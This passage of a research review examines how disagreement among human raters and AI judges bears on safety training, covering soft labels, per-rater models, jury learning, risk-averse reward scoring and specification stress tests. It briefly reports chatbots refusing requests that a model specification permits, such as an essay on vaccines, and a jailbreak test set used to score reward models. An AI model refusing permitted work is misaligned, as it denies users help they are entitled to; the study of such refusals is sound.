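| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive about contested pairs overall, but not about the strongly contested ones. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have little idea which ones people would dispute.

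When human raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both answers refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while plain statements that the model couldn't comply won 22%.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score answers to real users' requests. They used their classification model to estimate how divisive five leading chatbots' answers to each prompt were, and read the 50 prompts with the highest average divisiveness. In 21 of them, the dispute was whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different answer in five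 of them. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe would therefore lose points for following that policy.

Comply-or-refuse disputes made up 42% of these 50 prompts, but only 4% of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs that the same team had read. The prompts come from different sources, so the comparison is rough. Still, the top of the ranking may be more useful for finding value errors than an AUROC of 0.65 suggests, perhaps because people rarely give an answer the lowest score for its length or format. Nobody established that the complying answers were harmful. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors examine and remove such prompts. A developer could give the removed prompts to reviewers.

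### Predicting disagreement from the text

Many datasets have only one rating per item, so a developer might try to predict from the text which items would divide people. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained small models to do this on three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance in the ratings was about 0.3 to 0.45.

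Variance doesn't fully separate opposing camps from a wide scatter of opinions, so they also devised an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 1 if three raters choose the bottom of the scale and three choose the top, and 0.4 if one of five chooses the top and the rest choose the bottom. On items whose real index was close to 1, the models' predictions stayed around 0.4, so they identified these items as contested but not as the most contested.

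Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several reasons. Sharply divided items were rare in the training data. With only a few ratings per item, the measured disagreement is partly chance, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Some disagreement also depends on who happens to be rating. One comment that split raters condemned men who insult their girlfriends but quoted the insults, and a model can't predict from the text alone which raters will object to the quoted words.

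Larger language models can estimate rater disagreement without being trained on human ratings. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of raters would choose a given label. On a hate-speech dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.37, compared with 0.55 for a much smaller model trained on human ratings. On HelpSteer2's chatbot answers, the large models averaged only 0.14 to 0.18, and the small one was close to zero. Disagreement about hate speech therefore seems easier to predict than disagreement about chatbot answers.

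Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did even worse on divisive items, beating their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons where raters were strongly divided. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models' outputs were usually written as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional models' outputs took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 series, from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

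### Whether models are unsure where people disagree

A developer could check whether a model's uncertainty rises on contested items. A single AI judge's uncertainty rises very little. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

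Using several models may not identify contested cases much better than using one. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight image classifiers on two datasets that many people had labeled. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement between the models predicted human disagreement little better. On one dataset, CIFAR-10H, all eight models gave the same label to half of the images while the human labels were split. That figure exaggerates the problem, because about 50 people labeled each image and a single mistake was enough to split the labels. If each person mislabeled 1% of clear images, about 40% of those images would look contested.

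Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report a much closer match. They had 13 language models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and classified the same texts themselves. They measured disagreement between the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose one of two labels. One dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.14, and two give 0.26. In the studies where the three researchers' own labels were more consistent, disagreement between the models averaged 0.075 on texts the researchers agreed about and 0.250 on texts that split them. The other studies showed nearly the same contrast.

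Two differences may explain the better result. The 13 language models came from several developers and varied widely in size, while Singh and Pakrashi had trained all eight image classifiers on the same labels. People also disagreed for different reasons. Nakamura and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in their studies to unclear texts and instructions, and when they clarified the instructions for one study, agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Their coders answered questions such as whether a text was about fiscal policy. Models may well have trouble with the same unclear wording as people without sharing the experiences that make people disagree about harm.

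### What AI judges lose when they replace raters

AI judgments are cheap, which gives developers a strong reason to replace human raters altogether. But a single judge that returns one label per item produces no dissent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so using them for contested tasks such as hate-speech detection can hide a valuable diversity of opinion. The resulting dataset would have a higher agreement score even though it contained less information.

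AI judges also match some groups of raters more closely than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges' predictions with labels from different demographic groups. When given no demographic profile, every instruction-tuned judge matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters more closely than less-educated ones. If a developer replaced a mixed panel with one of these judges, the views most likely to lose influence would include those that majority voting already tends to remove.

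Using several AI judges restores some disagreement, but they won't necessarily disagree in the same way people do. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges rated answers to questions about culture. They agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another on general quality, but only 58% and 66% as well on two more subjective criteria. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, and concluded that they don't share a definition of safety. AI judges may therefore split over an answer that few people would dispute, because developers trained them differently.

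The best argument for replacing human raters is that language models may estimate a group's overall view more accurately. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that they can when the budget is small, the group is varied, or the available raters don't belong to it. This is plausible, since five outsiders guessing a community's average opinion will make large errors, and may all make the same ones. But an accurate average doesn't reveal an objection from one rater in five, which a reviewer would want to read. The paper still reserves human raters for cases that need context, participation or legitimacy.

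Nakamura and colleagues propose a compromise where several models label everything and people review the texts the models disagree on. This directs human effort to items that are more likely to be contested, but it misses items that people would disagree on and the models don't. In Singh and Pakrashi's tests, the classifiers were unanimous on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that had split human raters. A developer who adopts the compromise therefore also needs people, including members of the groups an answer may harm, to rate a random sample of the items that every AI judge agrees on.

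## Whether training that keeps dissent reduces harmful output

Human ratings can make a model safer only if the training method lets them change the model's behavior. Researchers have proposed several methods that keep dissent, and a lone objection has much more influence under some than others. If one of five raters calls a chatbot's answer harmful, a majority vote would label the answer "safe" and drop the objection.

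### Soft labels

A soft label records that 20% of the raters called the answer harmful. If the model predicts a probability p that the answer is harmful, training on the soft label minimizes:

loss = −0.2 × log(p) − 0.8 × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 20%. Training on the five ratings as separate examples has the same effect, because their average loss is the same formula. A majority label would instead push p towards zero.

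The dissent therefore only lowers confidence that the answer is safe. This does not affect a filter that blocks answers when p is above 50%. A filter with a threshold of 15% would block the answer, but it would also block any kind of harmless answer that one rater in five flags by mistake.

According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), researchers were already using rater disagreement in training in 2012, when they penalized a model more for errors on unanimous items than for errors on disputed ones. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a soft label records how many people disagree but not who they are or why, so a developer can't readily act on it.

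### Per-rater models

A per-rater model predicts each rater's own label before combining any of them. Davani and colleagues built theirs on BERT, a small language model that was then a standard choice for classifying text:

1. BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A separate small classifier for each rater, called a head, turns those numbers into the probability that this rater would choose each label.
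3. Training adds up the errors of the heads whose raters labeled the text and ignores the other heads.
4. For a new text, every head predicts a label, and the majority of heads decides.

For each text, training minimizes:

loss = sum, over the raters who labeled the text, of −log P(that rater's own label)

All heads share the same BERT network, so a head whose rater labeled few texts still benefits from everyone else's data.

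Davani and colleagues wanted to preserve the consistency in each rater's labels, which is lost in majority voting. Two posts containing the same phrase may go to different panels. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, the majority labels contradict each other, even if each rater applied their own standard consistently.

In the example with five raters, the dissenter's head learns the objection, but the other heads can still outvote it. The method sometimes reverses a panel's decision, because the final vote covers every rater in the dataset, not just those on the panel. The Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 raters, with about three ratings per post. A lone dissenter on a panel of three may have held the view that most of the 18 would have taken.

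In 2021 experiments, models with a separate output head for each rater matched or beat models trained on majority labels across seven tasks, one for detecting hate speech and six for detecting emotions. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among people better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, which made these models useful for finding contested items. The experiments didn't measure harmful output, because the models only classify text that people have written.

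A later variant, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), needs fewer heads because it groups raters who tend to agree and trains on each group's labels. This gave better results than training on majority labels or training one model per rater. Dissenters gain influence when grouped with like-minded raters, but a dissenter whose ratings resemble no one else's is grouped with people who rate differently.

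### Jury learning

Jury learning lets a developer choose whose predicted ratings count. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve people with equal numbers of men and women. The software draws raters who match that makeup, predicts how each would rate a new text, and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. To predict individual ratings, Gordon and colleagues combined a language model with techniques from recommender systems, which predict, for example, how a particular viewer would rate a film.

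How much a dissent affects a jury's rating depends on how the seats are allocated. Suppose a comment demeans a group that makes up 10% of the raters. Members of the group would rate its toxicity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and everyone else would rate it 0.5. The average would be 0.75 on a jury that mirrors the rater pool and 1.75 on a jury with half its seats reserved for the group. If the threshold for removing comments is 1.5, only the second jury would remove it. Reserved seats won't change the outcome for a dissenter whose own group also disagrees with them.

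Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for classifying toxic comments. Compared with the dataset's own raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

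The 2022 experiment showed that the choice of raters could change many of a classifier's decisions. It had no independent standard of harm, so it couldn't show whether the new decisions were better. The method does make the developer's choice of raters visible, and the software can also report the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

### Scoring an answer by its worst ratings

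The methods described so far mostly suit classifiers. For chatbots, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which includes their mean-and-variance model from the previous section. A categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Both minimize:

loss = −log P(a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer)

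Predicting the spread of scores doesn't protect anyone if the developer still ranks answers by their average scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also tested a risk-averse rule, which ranks each answer by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve with average r and standard deviation s, that score is about r − 2.33 × s.

Suppose a cautious answer has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a more helpful but more dangerous one has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Under the risk-averse rule, the dangerous answer scores −3.7 and the cautious answer scores −1.2, so the cautious answer wins despite its lower average.

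This rule can give a lone objector something close to a veto. If the model predicts that one rater in five would give an answer a very low score, that score determines the answer's rank, however much the other four like it. A lone rater who loves an answer can't raise its rank in the same way. The rule also applies to any kind of disagreement, so an answer can lose because raters disagree about its length.

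### Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) estimates a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences, then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible:

maximize: the smallest of (average reward for group 1, average reward for group 2, …)

In the college-advice example, the worst-off group gets a benefit of 0 from essay tips alone, 8 from a full explanation of the Pell Grant, and 9 from tips with one line about the grant. The max-min rule therefore selects the tips with one line about the grant, unlike a standard reward model or a ranking by average benefit.

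A lone dissenter has no influence unless the method identifies a group of people like them. Once it does, the group's size doesn't matter, so the method also protects a small group that wants harmful answers. The rule also assumes that the groups' rewards are on the same scale, which comparisons alone can't establish.

In one experiment, one group preferred positive text and the other preferred concise text, and the trained model wrote short, positive sentences. This shows that the method can satisfy two compatible preferences at once, but not what happens when a minority objects to something the majority wants.

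### A test with two conflicting standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether risk-averse scoring makes a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers, using models trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original rater 63% of the time when both used the same standard.

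Each reward model then scored the 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response from the jailbreak test used on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness models. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) later repeated the test with two more methods in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. The last column shows how often each model picked the answer that raters found more helpful on ordinary prompts, with risk-averse scoring where available.

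| Reward model | Prefers harmful response, average scoring | Prefers harmful response, risk-averse scoring | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | – | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian reward extrapolation | 28.3% | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| Pareto-optimal preference learning | 17.6% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

With average scoring, both versions of distributional preference learning did worse than the standard model. Their improvement came from the risk-averse rule, which used the predicted disagreement to choose between answers. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The drop from 25.1% to 20.3% amounts to nine of the 187 pairs and could easily be chance. The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% amounts to 22 pairs and is more convincing.

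Pareto-optimal preference learning did better than the standard model even with average scoring. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues start with many candidate reward models and put the comparisons in random order. They keep the candidates that get the first comparison right, then repeat this with each later comparison, skipping any that all the remaining candidates get wrong. After many rounds with different orders, they slightly alter the selected candidates and start again. If a dissenter's comparison comes first, only candidates that match the dissenter's choice remain in that round, so the final collection can include models that reflect minority views.

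These results are the most direct evidence that using disagreement can make a reward model safer, but the disagreement came from two sets of instructions. Half of the labels followed each set, so neither side was a minority. When two groups' scores differ by a fixed amount, a 90/10 split produces a standard deviation only 60% as large as an even split does, which gives a risk-averse rule a weaker signal. A developer who knew about the two sets of instructions could also have trained a separate model on each. Nobody trained a chatbot with these reward models, so the test shows which answers they would have rewarded, not what a chatbot would have written.

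### Seven models trained on the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained chatbots and measured their output. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses. The 1,761 items all concerned gender, and an "uncensored" model without safety filtering had written the responses. Participants rated how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that a response was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or hostile to a group. They rated four other qualities the same way, including helpfulness and emotional awareness. Each item had 3.1 raters on average, and the raters differed by at least one point on about 85% of items.

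The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimization to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average fall in toxicity compared with the same models before this training. The label counts are calculated from the study's counts of items, ratings and disagreements.

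| Ratings used for training | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each item | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and, even when it looks like noise, may be essential for safety.

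The training had few obvious side effects. On a general-knowledge test, the scores of six of the models changed by no more than three percentage points under any of these five versions. The largest model gained 2.5 points when trained on all ratings and lost 5.5 when trained only on unanimous items. Training on all the toxicity ratings also raised scores for emotional awareness, so the models were probably doing more than refusing to answer. Ali and colleagues didn't measure whether the responses became less helpful.

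### Whether dissent caused the improvement

The number of labels could explain part of the result. The full set had 5,475 labels, three times as many as the majority-vote set and about twenty times as many as the unanimous set, which had 260. A model trained on the unanimous set would probably improve less than one trained on the full set, even if the dissents contained no useful information. The poor result for unanimous items is therefore weak evidence that dissent matters.

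The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. If two raters give an item 1 and a third gives it 5, the majority label is 1, but the dissenter raises the average enough that it rounds to 2.

But averaging also cancels out random errors, so someone who thinks dissent is mostly noise would expect averaging to do well too. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this study because, with about three raters and five possible ratings, there was often no majority, as when three people gave 1, 3 and 5. The team broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating.

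Averaging hides how far raters disagreed, but keeping every rating separate reduced toxicity by only 0.013 more than averaging did, and Ali and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable. Preserving the disagreement itself therefore added little to the benefit of letting every rating influence the label. To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers could replace each dissenting rating with a copy of the majority's and keep the total at 5,475. If toxicity then fell by less than 0.242, the content of the dissents would have mattered.

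In another experiment, which comes closer to such a test, the team trained one set of models on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. The models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035. Since the items concerned gender and many insulted women, this suggests that the target group's ratings can make a model less harmful with the same amount of data. This effect was half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

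Toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242 when the team kept individual ratings but reduced the scale to "agree" and "disagree". Part of what majority voting loses may therefore be information about how strongly people object. However, the two-option version also left out neutral ratings, so it had fewer labels.

These results may not apply as well to commercial chatbots, because all seven models were "uncensored" versions, whose toxicity had more room to fall than that of a chatbot that has already had safety training. The toxicity ratings also came from an AI judge. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on average, but no one asked the original dissenters whether the new responses were better. Nor do the results separate topics on which raters disagreed from those on which they agreed, so they can't show whether dissent predicted where a majority-trained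 model would produce harmful output.

### Contested posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues found much less benefit from keeping dissent. In the HateXplain dataset, three raters labeled each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The team trained three BERT classifiers, one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a head for each of the 106 raters who had labeled at least 50 training posts. They tested the classifiers on about 1,900 other posts.

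| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions on contested posts that match a dissenter | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on contested posts for the first two classifiers and 28 points lower for the per-rater one. Overall accuracy, about 69% for all three, does not show this gap.

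The gap is partly a result of how the team scored the answers. The majority's label counted as correct, so a classifier that sided with a dissenter got no credit. Raters picked at random, one from each panel, and scored the same way would be right on every post where the panel agreed and on 67% of posts with a two-to-one split. That 33-point gap would not reflect the raters' judgment.

The last row of the table is more informative because it shows how often a classifier sided with a dissenter. Keeping dissent in the training data raised this share by less than two percentage points. For the per-rater classifier, the small gain may be due to how the heads were combined. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the heads' probabilities, which they point out can hide a minority view that individual heads have learned. They suggest jury learning as a better test, but it requires information about raters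 that HateXplain lacks.

The per-rater classifier was also less confident when it was wrong. On contested posts where raters had disagreed only over whether to label them "hateful" or "offensive", the average probability given to wrong answers was 71% with majority labels, 65% with soft labels and 50% with per-rater heads. Lower confidence on errors could help a developer choose posts for human review, but only if the classifier is more confident when it is right. The comparison doesn't show whether it is, because it covers only errors, and averaging heads that disagree lowers confidence automatically.

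### What the dissenters had noticed

HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the dataset can also be used to test whether dissenters had misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some raters called hateful and others offensive, which made up 43% of contested posts in the test set. They calculated the overlap between each pair of raters by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. If one rater highlighted four words and the other highlighted three of the same four, the overlap would be 0.75.

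Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed about the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most dissenters had therefore seen the same evidence as the majority but separated "offensive" from "hateful" differently.

This is good evidence that inattention doesn't explain the disagreement, but some raters may have misunderstood the definitions, which would also lead people to label the same words differently. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether the different standards were cultural or personal. They also tested only one dataset and one type of small model, and they offer their concern about reward models as a hypothesis.

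They conclude that developers should change how they collect ratings before they change how they train models. One proposal is to replace the choice between "offensive" and "hateful" with a graded scale of harm, so that a rater who thinks a post is slightly worse than the others do could say so without choosing a different category. Ali and colleagues' results with five-point ratings give this proposal some support.

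### The raters whom these methods predict worst

Per-rater methods can preserve a dissenter's view only if they predict that person's ratings accurately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, 2026) tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including an improved version of Davani and colleagues' method. For each rater, they calculated how often other people had given the same texts a different rating. They then compared this disagreement score with the algorithms' errors on ratings held back from training.

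The algorithms made larger errors on frequent dissenters. The squared error rose by about 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale for each standard deviation by which a rater's disagreement exceeded the dataset's average. On a 100-point scale, an increase of one standard deviation would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The pattern held when the team left out any one family of algorithms.

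The number of ratings a person had given had no significant effect on how well the algorithms predicted their other ratings. This is surprising if dissenters have stable views that an algorithm could learn. Careless raters would produce the same result, because random answers can't be predicted. But PluriHarms and *Beyond Demographics* both found that a person's past ratings help predict their later ones, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many of these algorithms also fill gaps in a person's ratings with patterns learned from other people, which works best for someone who rates as others do.

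Lowmanstone and colleagues studied correlations and left out methods that use demographic information, such as jury learning. Still, a jury's verdict depends on predictions of how its members would vote. If those predictions drift towards the majority's view, the verdict could leave out dissenters' objections even when a developer has reserved seats for them. Checking the predictions against new ratings from the same people would reveal the problem.

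## Whether disagreement predicts faults that appear later

A training method could preserve every objection and still give no early warning, because the objections might have nothing to do with the faults that users later encounter. To show that dissent predicts faults, researchers have to meet three conditions:

1. They record the dissent before anyone knows about the fault. Once a problem is known, it is easy to find an old objection that seems to have foretold it.
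2. They observe the faults later, in a finished model, and judge them without using the original ratings. Otherwise the dissent may be part of the definition of a fault.
3. They make the same observations for items that drew no dissent. If 5% of contested items lead to faults, the dissent is informative only if the rate for other items is lower.

The faults used to test this prediction should also come from real use where possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict how models behave in the real world, and some harms appear only after release.

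No published study of human raters appears to meet all three conditions, though developers may have run such tests privately. Several studies meet one or two.

### Human raters and later decisions

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. They tested two small Arabic language models trained on the majority labels, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received only instructions and a few examples. The three models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments the raters disagreed about and 9–23% of those they agreed on.

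This study has a comparison group, but like the HateXplain experiment, it counts a model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the majority label. When a panel splits two to one, a third of the raters also differ from that label, so the models did about as well on contested comments as the raters themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labels on HateXplain's disputed posts were never reliable, and differing from an unreliable label is weak evidence of a fault.

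The models also made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while the small models missed implicit sexism. Even if rater dissent identifies a risky topic, it doesn't predict whether a model will flag too much or too little.

Content moderation logs are dated records of real decisions. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities over five years. They counted a case as disputed if two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it, such as one removing a comment and another restoring it. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore what the bot had removed.

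These records can't show whether dissent predicts a reversal, because they count a case as disputed only when the decision was reversed. A mistaken removal that no second moderator reviewed counts as undisputed.

*Venire* (2024) describes a tool that predicts which cases will divide moderators and sends those cases to a panel. It cites two earlier studies in which moderators disagreed with one another on 23% and 13% of cases. Their judgments differed from the actual decision 28% and 26% of the time. These overall rates can't show whether the two kinds of disagreement occurred in the same cases.

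Appeals provide evidence of faults that is independent of the first reviewers' judgments. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on disputes with online platforms, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove content reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of those decisions, Courthouse News reported. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out of court dispute settlements*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, reports that Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than three-quarters of 1,500 decisions, though not always because the platform had been wrong.

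But only appealed decisions reach the center, and a reversal rate doesn't show whether the first reviewers were divided. A platform that kept each reviewer's vote could compare reversal rates for split and unanimous decisions. That comparison would meet all three conditions, at least for moderation decisions that people appeal.

### Twelve models as the dissenters

The closest large study of chatbot behavior measures disagreement among models instead of people. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, wanted to find situations that a model specification handles badly. Their method works as follows:

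1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Three AI models wrote user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, plus versions in which the user clearly favors one side. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.
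3. Twelve models responded to the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), then placed every model's response on the scale.

The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

disagreement = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

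Disagreement counts as high when the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores is 1.5 or more. The standard deviation is 2 if six models score 1 and six score 5, but 1.1 if eleven score 1 and one scores 5. When eleven models give the same score, the twelfth can raise the standard deviation past 1.5 only by scoring at the opposite end of the scale. The measure therefore detects broad splits much better than it detects a lone dissenter.

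The team looked for value errors by checking the five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's published specification. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full specification and classified each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

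| Scenarios | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the generated scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle column is partly expected, since five very different responses are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative because varied responses should also be more likely to include an acceptable one, yet all five models failed together more often. When the team sampled scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7% of low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of high-disagreement ones.

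Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the specification. For example, it tells models to assume users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, the model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. Retraining the model wouldn't resolve this conflict, but a developer who found it could rewrite the rule.

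Disagreement produces many false positives when used as a warning of such problems. Even at the high end, about nine in ten scenarios had at least one response that passed. Sometimes the models differed only in how helpful they were. For example, all of them refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defense, but only some suggested safer options.

Models that agreed with each other did not always comply with the specification either. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the team says breaks the specification's rule that no topic is off limits. Many people would defend that refusal, so the count of "failures" depends heavily on the standard used to judge them.

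### Disagreement among the judges

The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% and the other two about 36% each. In one scenario, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

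The team settled disputes among the judges by majority vote, the same step that removes dissent from human ratings. Under majority vote, all five models failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios. That share rose to 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Much of this increase would occur even if the judges flagged responses at random. They flagged 40% of responses on average. If each judge had flagged 40% at random, every response in a set of five would get at least one flag 30% of the time, but every response would get flags from a majority of judges only 0.5% of the time. The 49.4% therefore probably includes many mistaken objections.

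The 9.7% may still be too low. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that most disputes between judges came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights, so some of the outvoted objections were probably reasonable. Someone would have to read a sample of them to estimate how many. The judges also weren't independent of the models under test. All three were among the twelve models that wrote responses, and o3 was one of the five whose compliance they judged.

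The results may not carry over to human dissent. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, variation in GPT-5.6 Terra's answers was about as poor as a simple model based on word counts at identifying comments that divided people.

AI raters agree with one another more than people do, but the size of the difference depends on the subject. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human raters with three leading models on whether conversations showed harmful intent. For nonviolent crime, the human raters split on 301 conversations per 1,000 and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. Some of the human splits were probably mistakes, since the study found two recurring kinds of rater error.

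The largest gap in the stress-testing study is timing, because the same responses supplied both the disagreement scores and the failures. Nobody recorded disagreement before a model's release and then checked which faults appeared afterwards. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues write that disagreement "strongly predicts" violations, and *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeats the phrase. It is accurate only in the statistical sense that knowing one measurement helps to guess the other.

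### A single radiologist's suspicion

Breast cancer screening has the kind of follow-up that research on raters lacks. In Norway's national program, two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

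Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. The table combines the study's counts.

| Radiologists' scores and decision | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Both suspicious, recalled | 10,970 | 2,327 (21%) after recall |
| One suspicious, recalled | 8,810 | 697 (7.9%) after recall |
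| One suspicious, dismissed | 27,008 | 340 (1.3%) within two years |
| Neither suspicious | 437,096 | 2,385 (0.5%) within two years |

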